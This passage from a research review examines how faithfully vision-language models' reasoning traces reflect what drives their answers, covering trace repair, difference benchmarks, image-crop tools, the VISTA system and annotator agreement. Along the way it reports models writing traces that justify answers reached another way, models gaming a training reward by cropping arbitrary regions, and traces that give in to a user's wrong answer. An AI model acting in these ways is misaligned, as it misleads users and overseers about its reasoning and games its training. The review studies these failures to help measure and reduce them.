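| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Grounding improved in every row, although many repairs failed. Of the 5,532 sentences that the VLM had to rewrite, 2,217 (40%) were still ungrounded after three attempts. The paper states that over 90% of successful corrections took at most three attempts, but that figure excludes these failures.

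The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the model that finds errors and the model that scores the result are so similar. In a separate test, Claude 3.7's labels matched Claude 4's almost perfectly. The VLM therefore kept rewriting sentences until they passed a check by a model whose labels nearly always match the scorer's. Human labels for the repaired traces would be better evidence.

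Accuracy rose in five of the six rows, but better grounding did not reliably produce better answers. When Uppaal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find the errors, ThinkLite-VL's ungrounded rate on MMVP fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. Before any repairs, the model with the highest ungrounded rate on MMVP was the most accurate, and the one with the lowest rate was the least accurate. Some of the gains may also come from outside help, since telling a model that its description is wrong can reveal the right answer when a question has only two possible answers.

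Uppaal and colleagues did not test whether the repairs made the model's answers depend more on visual evidence. They point out that a model can get its answer directly from its internal features and write the trace as a justification. A repaired trace could simply be a more accurate justification.

### Spotting the difference

A statement can pass a grounding check even if the model guessed it. A model could mention a sink in a photograph of a kitchen without using the image at all, because kitchens usually have sinks. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing harder by showing models two nearly identical images and asking what changed. A model can't infer from general knowledge about kitchens that one particular chair went from red to green.

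The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs based on COCO photographs. In 2,000 of them, one object changes colour, moves or disappears, and the other 1,000 contain two to five such changes. A language model planned the edits, and people rejected pairs with visible flaws. Some changes can still be guessed, because there are only three kinds and the prompts favoured plausible ones, such as a new colour for a car or an umbrella.

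In one test, models answer separately whether two images are the same and whether they are different. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both. GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, but it also answered that 90.1% of the hard pairs were the same. A low contradiction rate can therefore mean a model consistently misses the difference between the images.

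On the pairs with several changes, the model first counts the differences. The next prompt states that count as a fact and asks the model to find the differences. The score is the share of claimed differences that GPT-4o judges to be real. The best of the 12 models, GLM-4.5V, scored 58.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.5%. Lv and colleagues call this score "Difference Reasoning Faithfulness", but it measures whether the claims are true, which is grounding. It is also harsh, because a model that overcounts must then contradict the prompt or invent a difference.

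### Not seeing, or seeing and writing something else

Lv and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model does not perceive the difference between the images, so it guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it perceives the difference but writes something that conflicts with it. In one example, the model's attention was highest around the food, which differed between the images, but its output described the images as identical.

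The second failure is closer to unfaithfulness, because the trace would misreport information the model had, but the evidence for it is weak. Lv and colleagues point out that GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences, while only 58.3% of its claims were true. However, a model can detect that two images differ without identifying what changed, and GLM-4.5V identified the right kind of object for only 57.2% of the changes.

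The attention maps are not conclusive either. High attention to a region means that information from it can reach the text, but the model may still have failed to detect what changed there. Zou and Marttinen's depth experiments provided stronger evidence, because strengthening the signal inside the model raised its accuracy.

To explain the failures, Lv and colleagues tracked attention across the layers of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Early layers gave a lot of attention to the system prompt, which contains general instructions, and little to the image. Attention to the image declined further as the trace grew. Some decline is expected, since attention weights add up to one and every new word can take a share.

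Lv and colleagues also compared a model's internal states when it answered the "same" and "different" questions. In examples with consistent answers, the cosine similarity between the two sets of states averaged more than 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In contradictory examples, it fell to about 0.83 in the middle and deep layers. The shift was mostly in the network's feed-forward parts, which previous research links to stored knowledge, while the attention parts stayed stable. They infer that learned associations can override weak visual evidence. But contradictory answers also use different words, which could lower the similarity regardless of what caused the contradiction.

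Their remedy, SAGE, changes how a model generates text without retraining it, in three ways:

- It increases attention to the image, with an adjustment for how fast that attention is fading.
- It reduces the feed-forward contribution to 90% wherever it diverges strongly from the attention contribution.
- It runs the model again with the most relevant parts of the image masked, then boosts words that the masking made less likely.

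Grounding improved with SAGE, although about two-thirds of the differences Qwen2.5-VL-7B claimed were still false. The share that were real rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, and the consistency score for the model's descriptions under the two questions rose from 38.2 to 43.8. Accuracy also improved, at least on simple questions such as those in POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8% to 86.1% on POPE, and Qwen2-VL-7B from 86.4% to 89.4%.

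SAGE was not shown to make answers depend more on the evidence the trace describes. Its masking step favours words that depend on the image, but those words may not affect the final answer. Researchers could test this by editing the image regions traces mention and checking whether answers change more often with SAGE than without it.

### Traces that contain pictures

Some models can add parts of the image to their traces. The model writes a command to zoom in on a region, and software inserts the enlarged crop. For the man at the bus, a crop of his feet would look like good evidence of which way he was going. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such crops affect the answers of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

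GPT-4o also judged the quality of the crops on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. Crops are relevant if they support the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o can answer correctly from them alone. Pixel-Reasoner's crops were relevant in 26.2% of its traces and sufficient in 41.0%, but 87.4% of its answers were correct. At least 46% of the traces therefore reached a correct answer even though their crops were not sufficient. Human annotators rated the crops as sufficient in only 43.7% of the traces, so errors in GPT-4o's judging don't explain this.

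The model also has the full image, so an insufficient crop is not necessarily a sign of unfaithfulness. To measure the crops' influence, Liu and colleagues replaced them with crops from the wrong part of the image and left the text unchanged. Separately, they kept the crops and inserted an error into the text. On V\*, the wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.05 percentage points and Pixel-Reasoner's by 1.64, and neither drop was statistically significant. The textual errors lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

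On questions about a single object, DeepEyes's evidence was usually grounded but had little influence on its answers. Its crops were sufficient 85.4% of the time, and replacing them lowered accuracy by only 0.87 points, a net loss of one question in 115.

The comparison between crops and text is uneven, however. The error inserted into the text supports a particular wrong option, whereas a wrong crop may contain nothing useful. Keeping the text fixed also hides any influence the crop had on it. For example, once a model has written "the glove in the crop is red", it can answer from that text without using the crop.

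### Replacing crops as they arrive

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, addressed the problem of fixed text by replacing each crop with a wrong one as soon as the model requested it. The model then wrote the rest of its trace with the wrong crop as input. The table shows the results on V\*.

| Model | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Runs that hit the limit on crop requests |
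|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Liu and colleagues' finding holds for their two models on this benchmark, but not for all models that use crops. The last three models' traces often included statements that a crop was not the one requested, and the models then kept requesting crops until they reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues required an answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal. The lost visual evidence probably explains some of the remaining drop.

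Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual crops. They took the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, and recorded how much this margin grew after a real crop and after a random one. The increase after the real crop minus the increase after the random one is the contribution of what the crop shows.

For DeepEyes, the margin grew by an average of 0.412 with a real crop and 0.359 with a random one, so most of the increase did not depend on the crop's content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it grew by 0.200 with a real crop and 0.001 with a random one. Its crops clearly mattered on average, but the model made 64% of its requests when the margin was already above 0.95, so a crop could add little to it. Even in a model that uses visual evidence, many individual crops may have no effect on the answer.

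### Rewarding better crops

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor crops to the training reward. Reinforcement learning rewarded these models for correct answers and for including crops, but not for choosing useful ones. A model could therefore earn the full reward by cropping any region and getting the answer some other way.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained copies of the same model with different rewards, supports part of this explanation. With a reward designed to encourage cropping, the crops were sufficient in only 7.9% of V\* traces, compared with 28.8% when the reward covered only accuracy and format. Rewarding the mere presence of crops can evidently make them worse. The experiment doesn't show that the reward also made the answers less dependent on the crops.

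Their remedy, Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, adds a term for crop quality:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is 1 if another VLM can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor *m* is larger when the crops are smaller than average for the model's attempts at that question. Without *m*, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, usually twice.

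SCCM improved the crops. On V\*, 61.3% of its traces had relevant crops and 75.9% had sufficient ones, compared with 26.2% and 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, whose training method SCCM builds on. SCCM was also more accurate than Pixel-Reasoner, scoring 91.1% against 85.9% on all V\* questions, but the gains on two sets of higher-resolution images were only 0.75 and 1.38 points. Across all the models they compared, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy.

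Unlike the studies of the other two remedies, this one also tested whether the visual evidence caused changes in the model's answers. Wrong crops lowered the SCCM model's accuracy on V\* by a statistically significant 3.66 points, or only seven of 191 questions. The average drops on the higher-resolution images were not significant, nor were the drops on V\* when the researchers replaced the crops with noise or masked the relevant object.

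Errors in the text also lowered the SCCM model's accuracy on V\* by 17.80 points, more than twice the drop for Pixel-Reasoner. SCCM may therefore have made the answers depend more on the whole trace, with the text still mattering much more than the crops. Replacing the crops as they arrive would be a better test because it would include their influence on the text, but none of Wang and colleagues' six models was trained with SCCM.

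## How do annotators label a trace as affected by spurious attributes?

The experiments so far measured influence by changing the picture, the question or the trace and running the model again. In an annotation study, people read finished traces and judge whether a spurious attribute played a part. Ye and colleagues ran the study that included the man at the bus to compare an ordinary VLM with their own system, VISTA (Visual-Information Separation for Text-based Analysis). Their study is a useful case because they published its instructions and an example.

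### A reasoner that can't see the picture

VISTA divides the work between two models. The reasoner is a text-only language model that receives the question and the answer options. The sensor is a VLM that receives the picture but not the question. The reasoner writes a thought, sends the sensor a query about the picture and reads the reply. It repeats this until it answers, for at most 24 rounds. The sensor keeps no record of earlier queries, so each query must make sense on its own.

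The sensor's instructions limit it to what is plainly visible, such as whether an object is present, its colour, its location, and what simple activity a person is doing. It must refuse queries that require inference, including any about people's intentions. For the man at the bus, the reasoner may query the sensor about which way he is facing but not whether he plans to board. If no reply mentions the crowd, the reasoner can't use the crowd to conclude that he is boarding.

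Ye and colleagues trained the reasoner with reinforcement learning on 641 questions, rewarding only correct final answers, and left the sensor unchanged. In the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is both VISTA's sensor and the ordinary VLM. SeedBench is a general benchmark of everyday scenes. Each answer is the majority vote of 11 runs.

| System | SpuriVerse | SeedBench subset |
|---|---|---|
| VLM, immediate answer | 37.50% | 75.31% |
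| VLM, with a reasoning trace | 47.42% | 77.60% |
| VLM, reinforcement learning on the same questions | 44.52% | 77.96% |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.29% | 68.86% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.79% | 76.40% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner, sensor never refuses | 51.37% | 77.33% |

The paper's headline gain of 16.29 percentage points compares trained VISTA with a VLM that answers immediately. The gain is 6.37 points over the same VLM when it writes a trace. VISTA did slightly worse than that VLM on SeedBench, so a general improvement in ability doesn't explain its advantage on SpuriVerse. Without the refusals, VISTA still scored about 4 points above the VLM, so refusals account for less than half of the gain.

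These accuracies are some evidence that VISTA relies less on spurious attributes, and they don't depend on anyone's reading of a trace. The SpuriVerse percentages all fit a total of 1,240 questions, the number of generated pictures in the benchmark that contain a spurious attribute. Yang and colleagues had also generated matching pictures without the attribute. The difference in accuracy between the two sets would measure each system's reliance more directly, but Ye and colleagues don't report it.

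### Thirty questions and a yes or no

Ye and colleagues then had annotators compare traces for 30 randomly sampled SpuriVerse questions. For each question, the annotators received one trace from trained VISTA, one from the ordinary VLM, and SpuriVerse's "gold" spurious attribute, which neither system had necessarily relied on.

The annotators answered yes or no to whether each trace relied on spurious attributes, or was affected by them, in arriving at the answer. The written guidance was one sentence that repeated the question, with no definition of "rely" or "affected" and no advice on borderline cases. Two annotators from a pool of four labelled each question independently, and a specialist in vision-language models checked their work and resolved disagreements.

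In the bus example, the gold attribute is a crowded scene. According to its description, the people around the bus may mislead a model into inferring that passengers are boarding.

The ordinary VLM's trace, which was labeled "yes", describes the man at the entrance and the people behind him. It notes that he is looking at the camera, so he may have stopped for the photograph. It then gives two reasons for answering "board": the others are already walking towards the bus, and he is where a person would normally stand to step in.

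In the VISTA trace, the reasoner asked what the man was doing. The sensor replied that he was standing near a bus and was either waiting to board or had just got off. The reasoner asked whether he was getting on, getting off or just nearby, and the sensor replied that he appeared to be getting off. The reasoner then asked what he was about to do, but the sensor refused to answer, and the reasoner chose "get off". Neither model mentioned the crowd, and the trace was labeled as not affected by spurious attributes.

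Both labels look reasonable, but an annotator could have chosen them without reading the reasoning. The attribute's description reveals that "board" is the mistake to look for, and only one of the two traces ends in "board".

### How certain is the result?

For the 30 questions, the annotators judged that 23 of VISTA's traces (76.67%) did not rely on spurious attributes, compared with 13 of the ordinary VLM's (43.33%). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 59% to 88% for VISTA and 27% to 61% for the VLM.

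The two intervals overlap slightly, but comparing them ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. McNemar's test uses this pairing. Let *b* be the number of questions on which only VISTA's trace was free of reliance, and *c* the number on which only the VLM's was. If neither system had an advantage, each of these *n* = *b* + *c* questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. For samples this small, the exact version of the test is safer than the χ² formula. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

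*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *c*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. Ye and colleagues published only the totals. These fix the difference between *b* and *c* at 10, but *c* could be anything from 0 to 7, because only seven of VISTA's traces failed.

| Only VISTA's trace free (*b*) | Only the VLM's trace free (*c*) | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|
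| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| 17 | 7 | 0.064 |

If the labels for the two systems were unrelated, *c* would be about 3. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, though whether it meets the usual 5% threshold depends on a number that nobody outside the project knows. The size of the difference is much less certain than the two-decimal percentages suggest.

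The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because this calculation treats the final labels as free of error. It also treats the questions as independent, but if the sample came from the 1,240 generated pictures, which include ten for every attribute, it would contain on average about three pairs of pictures that share an attribute.

The totals also help test whether annotators judged traces by their final answers. If accuracy in the sample was typical, VISTA answered about 16 of the 30 questions correctly and the VLM about 14. Annotators judged 23 of VISTA's traces to be free of reliance, so at least about seven of those traces must have led to a wrong answer. Annotators therefore can't simply have labeled VISTA's traces as reliant whenever the final answer was wrong. For the VLM, that rule could explain nearly all the labels, since annotators judged 13 traces to be free of reliance and about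 14 answers were correct. A breakdown of labels by correctness would settle this.

### "Rely on" or "affected by"?

The instructions combine two questions that can have different answers. Consider four traces that a VLM might write about the bus:

- "The others are boarding, so he is too." The trace gives the crowd as a reason. If the model would also have answered "board" for an empty street, the answer did not depend on the crowd.
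- "There is a crowd, but his foot is on the pavement, so he is getting off." The crowd affected what the model wrote, but the conclusion rests on something else.
- "He is leaning towards the door, so he is boarding." Here the crowd may have led the model to misjudge his posture. If so, it affected both the trace and the answer, and the trace gives no hint of this.
- "He is holding a ticket, so he is boarding." The crowd may have had no influence at all.

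Two annotators following the same instructions might label the second trace differently, one choosing yes because it discusses the crowd and the other choosing no because it dismisses the crowd. The third and fourth traces both appear unaffected, and annotators would need to experiment on the picture to tell them apart. A yes label can therefore mean anything from a passing effect on the wording to a decisive effect on the answer, while a no label may mean only that the annotator saw no sign of an influence.

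The word "rely" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the trace presents the crowd as a reason for the answer, or that the answer would change without the crowd. Without a definition, annotators will probably use the first meaning in clear cases and guess whether the second applies when the text is vague.

### Effects of the materials

Annotators need to know which attribute to look for, because otherwise each would have to guess which feature of the scene was misleading. But naming the attribute also encourages them to find it. An annotator who has read that a crowd may mislead the model will more readily notice "others are walking towards the bus" in a trace, and may treat an incidental mention as a reason for the model's answer.

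Researchers could measure this effect with a control. For some traces, they would give annotators an attribute that appears in the picture but has no bearing on the answer, such as the colour of the bus. The share of yes labels for these decoys would show how often the suggestion alone produces a yes.

The annotators could also tell from the format which system wrote each trace. VISTA's transcripts consist of labelled thoughts and queries, with occasional refusals, while the VLM's trace in the example is a numbered list followed by a conclusion. An annotator who knew that VISTA was designed to avoid spurious attributes could have favoured it unintentionally. Even one who knew nothing about the project might find short factual questions more neutral than a confident argument.

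*RECAP* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, describes a stricter procedure. Each annotator saw the image, the question and three anonymous traces from different systems in random order. Annotators could not see the correct answer and were instructed not to infer anything about grounding from a trace's final answer. They first had to match reference rankings on five practice samples. They then ranked the traces separately for grounding and for coherence, and rated how much they would trust each answer.

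None of those ratings measures reliance on a spurious attribute, but a study that does could use the same precautions. Anonymizing the traces would be harder with VISTA, because the format identifies the system even without a name. Researchers could rewrite both traces in a common style, but this could add or remove phrases that annotators are supposed to judge.

Ye and colleagues list the image among the materials for two other annotation tasks in the same paper, but not for this one, though they may have just left it off the list. If annotators didn't have the image, they couldn't check whether the man was getting off or whether anybody was walking towards the bus. They could still decide fairly well whether a trace gives the crowd as a reason, and not having the image would even stop them from marking a trace down for poor grounding. But it would make it harder to decide whether the crowd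 affected the answer, because the man's posture might suggest boarding even to someone who ignored everyone else.

### When the sensor is misled

A crowd can influence VISTA's reasoner only through the sensor, which processes the whole picture. If the crowd had led the sensor to reply that the man appeared to be getting on, the reasoner would probably have accepted this and answered "board". The transcript would have contained a different reply but looked just as neutral as the real one, and it still would not have mentioned the crowd.

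This is a realistic worry, because the sensor's second reply supplied most of the answer in the bus example. The query (getting on, getting off or just nearby?) was close to the original question. Telling whether a man in a still picture is getting on or off a bus also takes some inference, although the sensor treated it as simple observation. When people checked 100 of the reasoner's queries, they agreed with the sensor's decision to answer for 86% of the queries it answered. They judged that the other 14% called for inference and that the sensor should have refused them.

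Ye and colleagues also give an example of a spurious attribute misleading the sensor. The question is how many people are in a picture of two sculpted busts. The sensor repeatedly replied "two", apparently because sculptures look like people. The reasoner detected a conflict with an earlier reply that described two sculptures, followed up with a query about whether any people were present, and eventually chose the correct answer, zero. It could recover because it had several replies to compare, whereas nothing in the bus transcript contradicts the reply that decides the answer.

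In a separate task, annotators examined 100 wrong answers from VISTA, this time with the image and the correct answer. They attributed 56% of the errors to the sensor, 28% to the reasoner and 13% to other causes. Ye and colleagues attribute the missing 3% to rounding, but percentages of exactly 100 errors don't need rounding. Even so, more than half of the errors evidently came from the sensor. Nobody established how many of those were due to spurious attributes, and the traces alone would rarely show it.

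VISTA's design does make its transcripts more informative in one respect, because they contain everything the reasoner learned about the picture. If no reply describes a crowd, the reasoner can't have based its answer on one, although the word "bus" in the question might still have suggested boarding. The ordinary VLM has access to the whole picture as it writes, so it could have relied on the crowd without mentioning it. VISTA's transcript also contains a specific claim, that the man appears to be getting off, which anyone with the picture can check.

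### A neutral trace can be less faithful

The labels can show fairly well how often a trace presents the gold attribute as a reason for its answer. This is close to stated reliance, which Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured. Ye and colleagues treat it as a bad sign when a trace cites the crowd as a reason for its answer, whereas Balasubramanian and colleagues consider only such a trace faithful if the crowd changed the answer.

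Suppose removing the crowd would change the ordinary VLM's answer from "board" to "get off". Its trace would then have described a real influence, yet the annotators' yes would count against it. If the crowd had caused VISTA's sensor to err, the transcript would have left out a real influence, yet a no would count in VISTA's favour. A system could improve its score just by no longer mentioning the attributes it relies on, so the difference between 76.67% and 43.33% is little evidence of which system's traces are more faithful.

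Ye and colleagues call the property "reasoning neutrality" and make no claim about faithfulness. However, they conclude that VISTA's reasoning is less affected by spurious cues, which is a causal claim. The accuracy results support this claim better than the annotators' labels do.

### The same traces under other schemes

Other studies use labels that separate some of these questions. The table applies two of these labeling schemes to the bus traces and to the imagined transcript in which the crowd misleads VISTA's sensor. The first two labels in the top row come from a study, and the rest follow from each scheme's definitions.

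| Scheme | Ordinary VLM's trace | VISTA's trace | VISTA's trace with a misled sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | No | No, going by the text |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Relied | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Rahimiakbar and colleagues | Followed, acknowledged | Resisted, unacknowledged | Followed, unacknowledged |

Balasubramanian and colleagues' "discarded" label covers a trace that mentions a crowd but bases its answer on the man's foot. In a real example from their paper, the trace mentions that a hint favours the bookcase, then points out that the table is clearly in front of it. Annotators asked only whether that trace was "affected" could answer yes or no.

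A separate label for inconsistent traces also covers a mismatched option letter, but not double-checking or a far-fetched argument without a contradiction. Both bus traces are consistent by this standard. The ordinary VLM's argument based on the crowd is weak, but it leads to the answer given.

"Unmentioned" applies to both VISTA columns because the scheme describes only the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues used it only where the answer had changed with the cue. Without that condition, an unmentioned crowd could just as easily have made no difference to the answer.

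Of the three schemes, only Rahimiakbar and colleagues' distinguishes the last two columns, because it also records whether the answer followed the cue. The chosen option shows whether it did, so annotators don't have to judge this. A misled sensor would produce the answer "board" without mentioning the crowd, which they would count as a silent failure.

A "followed" label still doesn't prove that the attribute influenced the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues could compare each answer with a correct one given without the cue, but the bus example has no such comparison. The VLM might have chosen "board" anyway because the man was standing at the door.

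Their definition of acknowledgment is also harder to apply to natural scenes. A trace has to refer to the added mark or hint, not just name an object in the picture or repeat the suggested answer. In the bus example, the crowd is both the misleading cue and an ordinary part of the scene, so it is unclear whether "there are several people" should count. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also note that they don't separately label whether a trace endorses or rejects the cue. Adding such labels would combine the strengths of both schemes.

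### Labelling what the reasoning does

Another option is to leave influence out of the labels. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled kinds of behaviour in reasoning traces, then used statistics to see which were associated with biased answers. They studied text-only models on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown", and in others the text gives the answer. An answer counts as biased if it is wrong and matches the stereotype.

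The labels came from reading 40 to 50 traces, with help from Claude Opus 4. Each label has a definition and examples, and a trace can have more than one. Applying the labels to the bus traces gives mostly negative results.

| Label | Meaning | Ordinary VLM's trace | VISTA's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group assumption | Attributes a trait to a social group without support from the text | No | No |
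| Bias acknowledgment | Recognises that the reasoning may be biased | No | No |
| Meta reflection | Comments on the purpose or framing of the question | No | No |
| Outside demographic knowledge | Brings in facts about social groups | No | No |
| Outside topical knowledge | Brings in other facts about the topic | Yes, where people normally stand to board | No |
| Overthinking | Doubts excessively, or returns to the same option more than three times | No | Borderline |

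The scheme doesn't cover the main problem with the ordinary VLM's trace, because people near a bus aren't a social group. A version for images would need a label such as "infers one person's action from what others are doing". VISTA's transcript is borderline for overthinking because the reasoner states three times that the man is getting off. The longer transcript about the sculptures would almost certainly qualify, even though the repeated queries helped the reasoner correct the sensor. Trained VISTA averaged 7.31 rounds per question on SpuriVerse, so a label that penalises repetition would be a poor fit for it.

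Ramineni and colleagues used 100 traces labelled by two annotators to choose and check an LLM judge. They dropped two other labels, for missing logic and unresolved reasoning, because agreement between the judge and people was too low. The judge then labelled about 251,000 traces. Only 0.72% of answers from the two Qwen3 models used to look for predictors were biased.

Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. With a simple prompt and questions that could be answered from the text, the odds of a biased answer were about 7.6 times as high for traces labeled as overthinking. Part of this difference reflects length, since those traces averaged 885 tokens and the others 378. When the analysis controlled for length, the figure fell to about 2.5.

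Group assumptions are the label closest to openly stereotypical language. Ramineni and colleagues' coefficients imply that on ambiguous questions, where most of the biased answers occurred, a group assumption raised the odds of a biased answer about ninefold under the simple prompt. Openly biased reasoning was therefore a useful warning sign on these questions. The paper reports that group assumptions did not significantly predict biased answers, but that is true only of questions that the text settles.

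They also found that the wording of the question strongly affects the judge's labels. On 87 traces, labels from existing methods, which mostly judge how biased the reasoning is, correlated with biased answers at 0.22 to 0.30. Asking whether the reasoning was likely to lead to a biased conclusion gave a correlation of 0.46, and adding the list of behaviours raised it to 0.73. Traces usually state the option they favour, so the judge may have based its labels partly on the stated answer. But if wording affects a language model this much, "rely on" and "affected by" could easily produce different labels from people too.

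Ramineni and colleagues do not claim that the traces are faithful, and a behaviour that predicts biased answers need not cause them. But their approach gives annotators a question they can answer from the text. In the bus example, annotators would label whether a trace infers the man's action from the people around him, without deciding whether that inference affected the answer. Researchers would then remove the crowds from many such pictures and check whether the answers change more often when the trace has that label.

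## How well do annotators agree about reasoning traces?

If two people read the same trace about the man at the bus and only one decides that the crowd affected the reasoning, the label depends on who read the trace. Researchers therefore have several annotators label the same traces independently and measure how often they agree. Low agreement means some labels are wrong or the question has no clear answer, but annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they share a mistake.

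### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of traces that two annotators label the same way. Its weakness is that annotators sometimes agree by chance. If two annotators each answer "yes" to a random half of the traces, they will agree on about 50% of them. If each answers "yes" to a random 10%, they will agree on about 82%, mostly because both answer "no".

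Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. As *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) explains, *p*ₑ is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates of using each label and adding up the products. If each annotator labels 10% of items "yes", *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers generally accept values above 0.6 and regard values above 0.8 as strong, though these thresholds are conventions.

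Cohen's kappa applies when the same two annotators label every trace. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each trace, then corrects for chance using everyone's labels combined. A two-to-one split among three people counts as one-third, because one of the three pairs agrees. Each trace needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different traces.

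Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or the labels form a scale:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that researchers can choose how much each kind of mismatch between labels counts. Every mismatch counts equally for yes-or-no labels, but for grades from 0 to 4, researchers might use the squared difference, so that a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

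*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for individual annotators' grades on such a scale, below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. A panel's average grades had a reliability of 0.802 on a related measure. Several inconsistent annotators can therefore produce a usable average, provided their errors don't all go in the same direction.

### When "yes" is rare

Suppose two annotators judge whether the crowd affected each of 30 traces, and agree on 26. The table compares a set where "yes" is common with one where it is rare.

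| | "Yes" is common | "Yes" is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "yes" | 13 | 1 |
| Both answer "no" | 13 | 25 |
| Only the first answers "yes" | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second answers "yes" | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Share of "yes" labels that the other annotator matched | 87% | 33% |
| Share of "no" labels that the other annotator matched | 87% | 93% |

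The annotators disagree on four items in each set, but kappa is much lower when "yes" is rare, because their 87% agreement is only slightly better than the 82% expected by chance. Kappa is also less stable when "yes" is rare. If one annotator had changed a single "no" to match the other's "yes", kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.52. The same change in the first set would have raised it only from 0.73 to 0.80.

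Whether the low kappa is misleading depends on what the labels are for. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha can look poor when almost every label is "no", even if annotators rarely disagree, so it also reports percentage agreement. But the kappa of 0.26 matters to a researcher who wants to find the affected traces. Between them, the two annotators flagged five traces in the second set, and they both flagged only one of those. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) recommends checking agreement on positive and negative labels separately, which makes this problem easy to see.

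Another option is Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how common each label is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846 on the same labels, and these figures imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 88% of the time. But AC1 can be well above zero even when annotators label at random. Two people who each answered "yes" to a random 11.8% of the items would score about 0.74, so 0.846 is weaker evidence of reliable labelling than it seems.

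### Agreement about multimodal traces

Annotators agree fairly well on whether a trace mentions a particular cue. In their study of misleading marks and hints, Rahimiakbar and colleagues had two annotators review 100 responses. The annotators agreed on 86.4% of 66 judgements about image cues (kappa 0.682) and 91.2% of 68 judgements about text cues (kappa 0.799). These figures imply chance agreement of about 57% and 56%, so rare labels had little effect on them. It may be harder to tell whether a trace refers to an added mark or just describes the picture than to recognise a reference to a written hint. But the difference is small, since the annotators disagreed on nine image-cue judgements and six text-cue judgements.

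Islam and colleagues measured agreement on a harder question, whether a trace gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 responses without seeing each other's labels or those of the LLM judges. For each trace they thought gave in, each researcher also labelled where this began, using one of five categories: the reading of the image, the derivation, an expression of doubt, a mention of the user's belief, or the commitment to an answer. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa over the possible pairs.

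| Question | Two people | A person and the LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer give in? | 0.86–0.87 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Did the trace give in? | 0.84–0.91 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Where did the trace begin to give in? | 0.35–0.46 | 0.28–0.48 |

Fleiss' kappa for the three annotators was 0.87 on each of the first two questions. On the third, pairs of annotators chose the same category for only 55% to 62% of the traces that both had labelled as giving in. Each pair shared only 60 to 67 such traces, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the lowest kappa runs from 0.19 to 0.51.

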